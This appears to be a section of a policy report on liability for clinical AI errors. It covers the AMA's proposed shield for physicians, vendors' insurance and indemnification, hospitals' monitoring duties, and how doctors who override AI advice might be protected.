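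### Who should be liable

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an AMA framework from October also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who pays for the other party's legal losses.

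The American Medical Association (AMA) represents the physicians who would benefit from reduced liability, but it has a good argument about predictions that nobody can check. In one of its examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician can't verify the inputs. Holding her liable for the error wouldn't help her detect the next one, whereas the developer can test the model on thousands of patients and correct it everywhere at once. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA similarly told TechNation that it is misguided to place all the liability on the end user.

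A promise of human oversight can currently protect a developer from liability. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The public may reason in the same way. Bettelheim also quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

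Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because flaws in opaque models are hard to identify. But opacity doesn't justify doing no monitoring, since Otabor and colleagues detected EchoNext-Mini's inflated risk estimates without explaining any of its predictions. Hospitals also choose which model to buy, where to use it and how long patients wait for a confirming scan. This is a strong reason to hold them responsible for those choices, and to hold developers responsible for faults in the model and misleading claims about its accuracy. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

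The AMA's shield would not protect the radiologist in the mock-jury cases, where the AI was right and the patient came to harm because she overrode it. If the law protects doctors who follow wrong advice but not those who reject correct advice, deferring becomes safer for the doctor even when she has good reasons to override. Legislators could avoid this by protecting doctors who follow a hospital's tested rule for disagreements with the AI, whether the rule calls for deferring, overriding or ordering another test. A doctor who departed from the rule because she had information the model lacked, such as a test result from another hospital, would still need protection if her reasons were sound and she recorded them at the time.
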